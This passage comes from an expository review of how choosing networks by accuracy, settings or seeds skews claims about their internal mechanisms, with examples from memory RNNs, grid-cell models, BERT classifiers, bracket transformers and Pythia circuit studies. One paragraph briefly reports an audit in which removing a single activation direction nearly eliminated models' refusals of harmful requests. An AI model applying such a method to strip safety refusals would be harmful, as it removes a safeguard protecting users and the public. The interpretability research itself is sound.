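Combining the delays causes another distortion. Each delay accounts for half of all runs, but the short one accounts for 95 of the 135 successful runs (70%). An average over the successful runs therefore mostly reflects the easier condition.

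Even the figure of 35% is correct only if none of the failed networks had limit cycles, and some may have had them. In the limit-cycle model, a trial with a delay of 60 time units and a response period of 10 ends at 70. If the state takes 75 units to go halfway round the loop, it doesn't trigger a response before the trial ends, so the model fails completely although its mechanism is still a limit cycle. If every failed run in the long-delay example were like this, 95% of the networks would have limit cycles.

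A researcher could look for such cases by running the failed networks past the end of the trial, as Kurtkaya and colleagues did with the successful ones. The unstable networks are especially promising because they performed well at some point in training. Kurtkaya and colleagues have released their trained networks, which would make this much easier.

### An earlier study with four mechanisms

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, sorted 1,524 trained networks in a similar way. Each network received two signals, each based on a handwritten 0 or 1 and followed by a delay, and then had to report the sum of the two digits. To identify the mechanism, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped the trial at the end of a delay and let the network keep running without input.

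| Mechanism | Networks | Share | What the state does after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | 46% | Stays where it is |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | 35% | Drifts to a different resting point, whatever the input was |
| Limit cycle | 182 | 12% | Ends up circling a loop |
| Mixed | 105 | 7% | Settles or circles, depending on the input |

The indirect fixed-point networks, which store the memory in a slow drift, most closely match the slow-point networks. They retained the input over delays up to twice as long as those in training, then gradually lost it. The direct fixed-point networks did not lose the input, but they were much more sensitive to input noise. The mechanism therefore affects how a network behaves outside its training conditions.

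The table includes only networks that trained successfully. Ghazizadeh and Ching separately plot the share of trainable networks at each initial setting, and this share was low when initial connections were weak. The networks that started with weak connections and trained successfully mostly used one of the two fixed-point mechanisms. The table's totals therefore give less weight to conditions that favour fixed points than they would if every setting had produced the same number of successful networks.

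According to the study's preprint, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped training once the average error was below 0.01 on all trials. The shares in the table describe the networks at that point, and some of the indirect fixed-point networks might have developed limit cycles if training had continued.

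## Navigation networks: how often grid cells appear among successful models

In the memory networks, the learning rate and the delay affected which mechanism a network learned, so the share of each mechanism depended on the settings researchers tried. A dispute about networks that track their own position involves the same problem. Several well-known papers reported that such networks naturally develop units resembling the brain's grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 of these networks, and most learned the task without any grid-like units.

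### Grid cells and the earlier claim

An animal moving in the dark can work out where it is from its own movements, an ability called path integration. Neuroscientists think that grid cells, in a brain region called the medial entorhinal cortex, help with this. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers also call the pattern hexagonal because each point has six equally distant neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and the cells in a module share the same lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at only one or a few locations.

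To model this, researchers give a recurrent network a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated arena, and train it to output its current position. A 2018 *Nature* paper, quoted on a poster by Schaeffer and colleagues, concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, reports in its highlights that networks trained to path integrate "with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". If grids usually appear in networks that learn this task, that would help explain why the brain has them.

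### How the training target can produce a grid

A network can report its position in several ways, and the researcher chooses one as the training target. Schaeffer and colleagues compared five:

| Training target | What the network must output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Its x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar | Its distance and direction from a home point | None |
| Gaussian | The activity of many artificial place cells, each strongest at one location | None |
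| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a wider bump of activity subtracted from each narrow one | Very rare |
| Difference of softmaxes | The same, with both sets of bumps rescaled before the subtraction | In some networks |

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the target matters. Any map of activity is a sum of waves of different lengths. During training, the hidden units tend to take on the waves that are strongest in the target. For a Gaussian bump, the strongest component is constant across the arena, so the theory predicts no repeating pattern in a large arena. Subtracting a wider bump can cancel the constant component and leave waves of one length as the strongest. If the units can't have negative activity, the theory predicts that they will tend to combine three such waves at 60° to one another, which form a hexagonal grid.

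The cancellation depends on how the researcher scales the bumps. In the softmax version, each set of bumps adds up to 1 across the artificial place cells. Ignoring the arena's walls, the strength of a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

where σ_E is the width of the narrow bump and σ_I that of the wide one. This is zero for the constant component (k = 0). With widths of 12 and 24 cm, it is largest for waves about 78 cm long. If the two bumps have equal heights instead, they don't cancel, because the wide one has four times the volume. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a series of earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but that the code behind them used the softmax version. When they trained networks on the targets as described, no grids appeared.

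### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer and colleagues varied the type of recurrent network, the activation function (which determines how a unit responds to its input), the optimiser, the initial parameters, the regularisation, the seed and the target. For bump-shaped targets, they also varied the widths and the number of locations per artificial place cell.

They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres across. They based this threshold on the noise in the procedure that reads a position from the network's output. A second threshold determined whether a network had grid-like units. To score a unit, they mapped its activity across the arena and compared the map with shifted copies of itself, which reveals any repeating pattern. They then rotated the result and measured its correlation r with the unrotated version:

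$$\text{grid score}=\frac{r_{60}+r_{120}}{2}-\frac{r_{30}+r_{90}+r_{150}}{3}$$

A triangular lattice looks the same after rotation by 60° or 120° but not by 30°, 90° or 150°, so it has a high grid score. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8.

According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), an article from the MIT institute where Fiete works, nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had grid-like activity. If the total was 11,000, the approximate counts are:

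| Group | Networks | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| All training runs | 11,000 | 100% |
| Failed the task | 1,100 | 10% |
| Learned the task, no grid-like unit | 8,910 | 81% |
| Learned the task, at least one grid-like unit | 990 | 9% |

The number of networks with grid-like units may be slightly lower, since Schaeffer and colleagues report in an online summary that under 10% of the successful networks had them.

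The accuracy filter can't explain why grids seemed typical, because only a minority of all runs had grid-like units. The share was 9% if none of the failed networks had them and 19% if all of them did.

### How the choice of settings made grids look typical

Even with the difference of softmaxes, whether grids appeared depended on details. Schaeffer and colleagues report in their summary that a bump width of 12 cm worked well, while 11 and 13 cm did not. They also made the artificial place cells more realistic by letting them fire at several locations and over areas of different sizes, as real place cells can. The networks then tracked position equally well but developed no grid-like units.

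A researcher who publishes only the settings that produced grids can train 100 more networks with those settings, find grids in most of them and truthfully report that the result is reproducible. But these networks represent only the chosen settings. Choosing settings this way selects networks for their internal form, as the circularity filter does in modular addition, even though the researcher discards no runs.

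Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is how the earlier results came about. They infer it from how specific the settings were, not from a record of failed attempts. They add that the difference of softmaxes does not improve path integration, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to choose it. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who did not take part in the study, told the McGovern Institute that because networks have so many parameters, a match to an existing result is less surprising than a successful prediction.

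### How far the 10% depends on the sweep

The 10% figure also describes a selected group of networks. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test every combination of settings, so they decided how many networks to train with each target. Suppose that half of the successful networks with a grid-friendly target develop grids and that no others do:

| Successful networks with the grid-friendly target | Successful networks with other targets | Networks with grids | Share with grids |
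|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 | 0 | 990 | 50% |
| 1,980 | 1,980 | 990 | 25% |
| 1,980 | 7,920 | 990 | 10% |
| 1,980 | 17,820 | 990 | 5% |

The grid-friendly target works equally well in every row. Only the number of other networks changes.

The real sweep included many networks with Cartesian or polar targets, which never produced grids. An earlier preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues lists the values they planned to test, which multiply out to 4,608 combinations for Cartesian targets and 1,152 for polar ones. If they ran all of these and included them in the final total, the two targets account for about half of the 11,000 networks, and the share with grids would be roughly twice as high without them.

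Schaeffer and colleagues say their search favoured grids because it concentrated on settings close to ones that had already produced grids. This may be true for the bump-shaped targets, but the Cartesian and polar networks lower the percentage. Whether 10% is too high or too low depends on which population of networks it is meant to describe, and there is no standard list of settings that a typical researcher would try.

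The number of networks counted as grid-like also depends on the grid-score threshold, since a lower threshold includes more of them. Experimenters have used thresholds of 0.3 and 0.349 for real neurons, and modellers have used 0.3 and 0.37 for artificial ones. Schaeffer and colleagues considered these far too low, because artificial units with scores above 0.4, and sometimes as high as 1.3, often looked nothing like grid cells. They disagreed about which threshold to use and compromised on 0.8.

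The one-unit rule may, on the other hand, overcount by including networks whose only high score occurred by chance. Each network had 1,024 hidden units. If each unit independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold by accident, about 9.7% of networks would have at least one unit that did (1 − 0.9999¹⁰²⁴). The true rate of accidental passes is unknown, but even a very low rate could account for much of the 10%.

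Two conclusions don't depend on the mix of settings. Thousands of accurate networks had no unit above the threshold, so path integration does not require units that meet this definition. Grid cells also appeared with some targets and not others, so the target has a large effect on whether they form.

### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agree with their theory, because hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. Under the theory, grids require a training target whose strongest waves have a suitable length, artificial place cells that respond similarly throughout the arena, and hidden units whose activity favours hexagonal patterns, for example because it can't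 be negative. Networks that output x and y coordinates don't meet these conditions, so their lack of grids is not evidence against the theory.

This is a strong objection to using the 10% figure as a test of the theory. If 1,100 of the 9,900 successful networks met the conditions and 990 of those 1,100 developed grids, the theory would have been right about 90% of the networks it applies to, even if only 10% of all successful networks developed grids. A fair test has to include only networks that meet the conditions.

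The two groups disagree about what happens in those networks. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, report that the reply showed robust grids for bump widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas their own sweep covered 8 to 20 cm. The reply also used networks with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep with the larger networks, the grids were again highly sensitive to width. Both results can be right if grids form reliably only within a narrow range, but the reply's result conflicts with the earlier statement that 11 and 13 cm don't work.

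Differences of Gaussians are a harder test of the theory. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the relative heights of the two bumps within the range where the theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than the networks trained on the softmax version. Its narrow bump was about 3.57 times as high as its wide one, close to the ratio of 4 at which bumps of 12 and 24 cm would cancel in an arena without walls. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly. The theory therefore helps identify where grids can occur, but meeting its conditions doesn't guarantee them.

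Sorscher and colleagues also released code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on a high rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. When they reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked its position.

Part of the dispute is about which networks the claim covers. Schaeffer and colleagues test the broad claim that learning to path integrate is enough to produce grid cells, and their thousands of counterexamples refute it. Sorscher and colleagues defend a narrower claim about networks that meet particular conditions. Some headline statements in the earlier papers left out those conditions, so the narrower claim was easy to mistake for the broad one.

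### What later work adds

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the dispute and don't think sensitivity to settings refutes the theory, because the brain could use the settings that work. They are more concerned about the choice of target, because a difference of Gaussians fits real place cells less well than a plain Gaussian, yet the theory needs it to produce hexagonal grids.

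They nevertheless conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when required to path integrate and encode position under biological constraints, mainly nonnegative activity and low firing rates. They add that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. Several of the successful models are also trained to preserve distances, so that nearby positions have similar internal states. *Hexagons all the way down* describes the link between grids and path integration in early models as weak, and notes that distance-preserving objectives have improved the grids, with every unit grid-like in one model. These results show that some designs produce grids reliably, but not how common grids are among all designs that solve the task, since researchers are less likely to publish the designs that failed to produce them.

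A network's grid-like units may not be part of the mechanism that tracks its position. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which other units, active in parallel stripes across the arena, seemed to do the path integration. The networks could track their position without the grid-like units. A grid score measures how closely a unit's activity resembles a grid, so researchers also need to intervene on the unit to find out whether the network uses it.

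The number of grid cells counted in a network can depend heavily on the score threshold. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal would sense next, without giving it position as a target. It reported 58 grid-like units (2.8% of the network) at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 (26%) at 0.1. The larger group includes units with locally triangular patterns that were distorted near the walls, so the lower threshold may recover real structure that the score misses, as well as admit weaker patterns.

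Their thresholds are not directly comparable with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because they calculate the score differently:

$$\text{grid score}=\min(r_{60},r_{120})-\max(r_{30},r_{90},r_{150})$$

Suppose a unit's correlation is 0.5 at 60° and 120°, 0.3 at 30° and 150°, and −0.3 at 90°. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used gives a score of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which passes a threshold of 0.37. This one gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which fails a threshold of 0.3 but passes one of 0.1.

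The number of grid-like units also varied widely with the seed. Across ten seeds, Wang and colleagues found an average of 30 at the 0.3 threshold, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The network with 58 had almost twice the average. The number of place-like units varied much less, at 299.4 ± 4.9.

Wang and colleagues then trained one network at each of 1,000 combinations of noise, memory decay and missing sensory input. They report that grid and place cells coexist robustly across these settings. However, place cells dominate in some settings, and grid-like patterns do not emerge when too much of the input is missing. They used the looser threshold of 0.1 here, so the result may not hold under the stricter definition they used elsewhere in the paper.

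## Language classifiers: equal test scores, different rules

The navigation networks passed or failed based only on their average error in a simulated arena. The choice of test can matter as much as the threshold, because no threshold can separate networks whose rules give the same answer to every question on a test.

An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kind as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples of a different kind. Researchers often build out-of-distribution tests from cases where two rules that agree on the training data give different answers, so a network's answers show which rule it follows.

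Researchers can filter networks by their accuracy on either in-distribution or out-of-distribution tests. If two rules earn perfect in-distribution scores, an in-distribution filter keeps networks with either rule at the same rate. An out-of-distribution filter, however, may keep nearly every network with one rule and none with the other.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT, training each one further to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies were all trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and differed only in the initial parameters of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples.

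A network can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut gives the right answer that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but also the wrong answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set that includes many sentence pairs for which such shortcuts fail.

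| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| All HANS pairs for which the shared-words shortcut fails | 5% | 55% |
| Only those with subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% |

Most copies scored below the 50% that guessing would give on these HANS pairs, with an average of 28%. On the pairs where the shortcut works, every copy scored at least 93%. On MNLI, two copies gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions.

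An accuracy threshold of 83% on MNLI would have kept all 100 copies. Depending on the seed, a researcher who analysed one of them might have found a network that almost always follows the shortcut or one that often avoids it. McCoy and colleagues measured only the copies' answers, so their results show that the copies learned different rules but not how the copies implement them.

### What a slightly stricter cutoff would remove

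In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) re-examined the same 100 copies. They blended the parameters of pairs of copies in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss stayed low for every blend of some pairs but rose in the middle for others. This divided the copies into a group of 88, which tended to use sentence structure, and a group of 12, which treated sentences more like unordered collections of words.

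| | Larger group (88) | Smaller group (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average on HANS pairs for which the shared-words shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The best MNLI score in the smaller group was about 84.2%, so a cutoff just above that would have removed all 12 of its runs. If the larger group's scores follow a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 74 of its 88 runs would have passed. Few researchers would choose 84.2% as a threshold, but keeping only the best 70 runs would also have removed the smaller group.

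Ordinary test scores can even separate groups of networks better than diagnostic test scores. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to recognise duplicate questions and again found two groups. The best network in the smaller group scored five standard deviations below the larger group's average on the ordinary test, but only 0.6 standard deviations below it on the diagnostic test. However, they formed the groups using the same data as the ordinary test, which may exaggerate how well that test separates them.

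*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) also finds that in-distribution accuracy partly predicts generalisation. Across 278 pretraining seeds, the correlation between the two was 0.51 after plain fine-tuning and 0.67 after regularised fine-tuning, so in-distribution accuracy accounts for about 26% and 45% of the variation. Filtering on it would favour networks that generalise well, but the generalisation of the networks kept would still vary widely.

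In the same work, the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variation in generalisation across seven seeds. But the researchers had chosen those seven to cover the whole range from poor to good generalisation, which tends to inflate such a figure. When they repeated the analysis with 43 randomly chosen seeds, the pretraining seed still mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

The share of 12 in 100 is specific to one model and one way of fine-tuning it. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that the base version of BERT averaged 54% on HANS as a whole with one training program and 69% with another, despite nearly equal MNLI scores of 83.7% and 84.0%. A larger version reached 72% and 78% on HANS. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining.

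### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internals reveal its rule. They trained 270 small transformers to label sequences of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a sequence is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nested rule, the closing brackets so far must also never outnumber the opening ones as the sequence is read from left to right.

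| Sequence | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training and in-distribution test |
| `((()` | False | False | Training and in-distribution test |
| `())(` | True | False | Out-of-distribution test only |

The first three symbols of the last sequence contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the sequence breaks the nested rule even though the totals match. Li and colleagues scored the out-of-distribution test by the nested rule. A network that exactly follows the equal-count rule gets 0%, and one that exactly follows the nested rule gets 100%.

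The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations, with five sets of initial parameters and three data orders. They required an in-distribution accuracy of at least 99%, and all 270 networks reached it. The accuracy filter therefore removed nothing, yet the out-of-distribution scores varied enormously:

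| Out-of-distribution score | Networks | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66 | 61 had one layer and 5 had three |
| About 55%, from a first-symbol rule | 18 | All had one layer |
| At least 90% | 28 | 15 had two layers and 13 had three |
| Other scores | 158 | Mostly two or three |

All 270 classifiers belong to the same Rashomon set if the margin is one percentage point of in-distribution accuracy, but only three followed the nested rule on every out-of-distribution sequence.

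The 18 networks in the second row labelled an out-of-distribution sequence true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for in-distribution sequences, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on in-distribution data. An analysis of these networks on such data could easily miss the rule.

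A network can also do well on the out-of-distribution test without checking the nesting. Every nested sequence has equal counts, so whenever the two rules disagree, the correct answer under the nested rule is false. A network that labelled every unfamiliar sequence false would therefore score 100%. Li and colleagues observed that networks do tend to answer false on these sequences at the start of training. A high score is more convincing if it persists after the network has learned to label ordinary sequences correctly, but it still doesn't prove a particular mechanism.

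### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

An attention head sets how much each earlier symbol contributes to the current step. Li and colleagues examined attention at the end of each sequence, where the network produces its answer. They called a position a violation if the sequence up to and including it had more closing than opening brackets. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation.

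A head tracks violations in a sequence if a single cutoff separates its attention to the violations from its attention to all other positions. If its attention to the four symbols of `())(` is 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, a cutoff of 0.3 separates the violation, the second `)`, from the rest. A head also counts if it gives the violations less attention than every other position. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the sequences that contained both violations and other positions.

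Most of these heads fell into two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does so only if the sequence ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Of the networks with hierarchical heads on in-distribution data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

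No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution test. However, 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the head could predict the rule in networks they had set aside. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network with the nested rule ranks above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

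| Information used | Settings already seen | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, a researcher could predict the rule better from the settings than by looking inside the network. The attention pattern was more useful when the settings were new.

Li and colleagues could measure this association only because they kept the networks that failed the out-of-distribution test. If they had kept only the 28 that scored at least 90%, they could have reported how many had a hierarchical head, but not whether the head was rarer in networks with the equal-count rule.

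### What happened without the attention pattern

To test whether the networks use these heads, Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal attention to every earlier symbol. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but out-of-distribution accuracy changed much more. It fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if the heads help to apply the nested rule, and rose in networks with sign-matching heads, so in these networks the attention was interfering with the rule it predicted. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

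These opposite effects appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on out-of-distribution sequences. When they used in-distribution sequences instead, removing the attention pattern tended to lower out-of-distribution accuracy for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on in-distribution data consistently favoured violations on out-of-distribution data. The evidence that a head can predict a rule while working against it is therefore strongest for heads identified on out-of-distribution data.

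The choice of test also affects how important a mechanism appears. A researcher who removed the attention pattern and measured only in-distribution accuracy would probably conclude that it hardly mattered. The effects on the two kinds of data had a correlation of only 0.24.

### Runs that never settle on a rule

The intermediate scores of some bracket networks could mean that some runs never settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) had studied such runs in transformers that turn English statements into questions. A hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" correctly becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary instead, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules worked on the training questions because the first auxiliary was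 always the main one.

Qin and colleagues also trained the networks to copy statements, and varied the sentence structures in this part of the data. They used five mixtures and 50 seeds for each. All the networks learned the in-distribution task perfectly, but on sentences that separate the rules, the accuracy of some runs swung up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability with total variation:

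$$TV=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here T is the set of saved versions of the network, one for every 2,000 training steps, and Acc is the out-of-distribution accuracy. A run that alternates between 30% and 70% accuracy has a total variation of about 0.4, while one that rises once from 0% to 100% over 150 saved versions has about 0.007. A high value therefore indicates repeated swings rather than a single change of rule.

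Across the five mixtures, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, meaning they had settled on the linear or the hierarchical rule. The unstable runs ended at scores in between. Qin and colleagues point out that the scores form two clear groups only when the unstable runs are excluded.

Suppose 15 of 50 runs settle on the hierarchical rule, 10 settle on the linear rule and 25 keep swinging. If a researcher excludes the unstable runs, 60% of the remaining networks use the hierarchical rule and 40% use the linear one. Those percentages are correct for the stable runs, but only 30% of all the runs settle on the hierarchical rule, and half settle on neither. An in-distribution accuracy filter would not have removed any of the 50 runs.

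Stable training does not guarantee that a network learns a general rule either. When the statements had very few sentence structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures similar to those they had seen. On very different structures, their accuracy was about 25%, the level Qin and colleagues expect from guessing.

As with the memory networks, the result also depends on when training stops. In every run on the original training data, out-of-distribution accuracy reached 0% after the training loss levelled off and began to rise only later. A researcher who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have concluded that these transformers always learn the linear rule.

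Li and colleagues later looked for an attention pattern in 79 networks trained with the same procedure. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers focused on the main auxiliary. The reported rates imply that about 45 of these 59 networks (76%) mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head (40%). Removing the pattern changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so the pattern helped predict which rule a network followed but was apparently not necessary for applying it. Li and colleagues tested each network at only one point in training, so if some were still switching between rules, the association may have been weaker than it would be among stable runs.

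Differences between seeds can also mislead researchers who compare models of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that, at many model sizes, the scores of networks trained on addition fall into a high group and a low group when the networks are tested on numbers longer than those in training. Depending on the seed, performance may appear to improve smoothly or to jump as models grow.

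### Ten networks and two filters

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks on the bracket task and gets the following results:

| Networks | Rule on out-of-distribution sequences | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Networks with a hierarchical head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nested | 100% | 95% | 3 |
| 4 | Equal-count | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | First symbol | 100% | 55% | 0 |

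An in-distribution filter of 99% keeps all ten. An out-of-distribution filter of 90% keeps only the first four.

With all ten networks, the researcher can estimate that training leads to the nested rule 40% of the time, although the sample is so small that the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. The researcher can also compare networks with different rules. Three of the four nested networks have a hierarchical head, compared with one of the other six. This is weak evidence of an association, because a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Although all ten networks have perfect ordinary scores, they do not support the claim that transformers solve the bracket task by checking the nesting.

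The four networks are a better sample for studying how a transformer applies the nested rule. The researcher can look for steps they share and test those steps with interventions, without averaging over networks that do something else. But all four passed because they follow the rule, so the researcher can't use them to estimate how common the rule is or to show that hierarchical heads distinguish nested networks from the others. If the researcher reports only that three of four successful networks have the head, a reader can't tell whether it is equally common among the other six or rarer, as it is here (one of six).

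The researcher should also say which out-of-distribution test the four networks passed. If the 5% of sequences they misclassify are all very long, all four could fail a test made up of such sequences but would score 100% on a test made up of short ones.

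## Pretrained language models: choosing runs, tasks and prompts that succeed

Li and colleagues could compare 270 bracket networks because each one was small. Pretraining a language model takes far more computing power, and developers usually release only one finished run of each model. Researchers studying how these models do something can't train a hundred of them and discard the failures, so they choose a model, a task it performs reliably, and prompts that bring out the behaviour.

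The best-known exception is Pythia, a family of language models released for research on training. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A later release added 45 runs, nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These runs show how much language models can differ when only the seed changes, though even the largest is much smaller than commercial models.

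### Choosing tasks that models already do well

A circuit study usually begins with a behaviour that the model already shows, because a model that fails at the task has no successful behaviour to trace. The researcher writes prompts that elicit the behaviour, chooses a score, and tests which parts of the model affect the score.

One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "Maria and Paul waited at the station. Paul handed the ticket to". The correct next word is "Maria", the name that appears only once. Researchers usually count an answer as correct if the model gives this name a higher probability than the other, so random guessing scores 50%. Even small language models can do well on IOI, which is one reason so many studies use it.

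To test a statistical method for auditing claims about circuits, He and colleagues selected cases by accuracy. Their simulated audits of Pythia runs included only combinations of task and checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with at least 90% accuracy. They also ran live audits on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. These audits covered 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task, all with at least 98.2% accuracy.

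They also selected models by behaviour in an audit of refusals. They tested whether removing one direction, a particular pattern of activity inside the model, would stop it from refusing harmful requests. In the five of the seven models that refused most of these requests, the refusal rate fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Restricting the result to these five makes sense, because removing a direction can't reduce refusals much in a model that rarely refuses. But the result does not show what causes the refusals the other two models do make.

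The choice of task also affects general claims about circuits. In the Pythia runs, He and colleagues found that two to four attention heads were enough for subject–verb agreement and for choosing "he" or "she". For induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, they found no sufficient set with fewer than twelve heads. A researcher who studied only the first two tasks could easily conclude that circuits typically need only a few heads.

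### The Pythia seed that never learned the task

Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough search can match almost any network to any algorithm, and they tested this on IOI. Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. In the example, the giver, Paul, is named second, so the algorithm answers with the name of the first person. If the researcher copies this variable's value from a sentence in which the giver is named first, the model should answer "Paul" instead.

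They compared two kinds of alignment map, the function that transforms the network's internal state before the swap. Linear maps work like the rotation in Distributed Alignment Search. Non-linear maps are small neural networks, so they can transform the internal state in more complicated ways.

Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment on five seeds of Pythia-410m. One seed had not learned IOI by the end of training. Another learned the task, but they found no alignment with the candidate algorithm, even with a non-linear map. They write that all other seeds reached a perfect alignment with the non-linear map. They plot each seed's IIA without listing the values, and they don't say whether "all other seeds" includes the one that failed the task.

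Their other experiments give clearer evidence about inaccurate networks:

| Network | Solves IOI? | Result with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m, fully trained | Yes | Near-perfect IIA |
| Pythia-31m and 70m, fully trained | No | Alignment found, but with lower IIA |
| Untrained models of four sizes | No | Perfect IIA |
| Pythia-410m, fully trained, tested on new names | Yes | Perfect IIA |
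| Pythia-410m, untrained, tested on new names | No | No alignment found |

With linear maps, IIA roughly tracked accuracy during training and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. An accuracy filter would therefore remove mostly networks with low IIA, as one would expect, since ordinary mistakes lower IIA.

With non-linear maps, an accuracy filter would remove the most obvious false matches, such as those with untrained networks. It would not make the remaining scores trustworthy, because the proof by Sutter and colleagues assumes that the network solves the task, so it covers the networks a strict filter keeps.

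Testing on new names was a better safeguard. In the main experiment, the training and test data for the alignment map shared no sentences but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained network but still matched the trained one perfectly. The untrained network's map had apparently depended on the names it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues ran this check only on Pythia-410m, so it may not work as well on other models and tasks.

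An accuracy filter would keep the seed that learned IOI but could not be aligned, yet a researcher might still drop it because the method gave no result. Dropping it would filter on internal form, as the circularity requirement does in modular addition. Sutter and colleagues suspect they did not train the alignment map well enough. They had seen a similar risk with an untrained Pythia-31m, where the map's loss barely changed between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then fell suddenly. If they had stopped during the plateau, they might have concluded that no alignment existed.

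### When accuracy falls below chance

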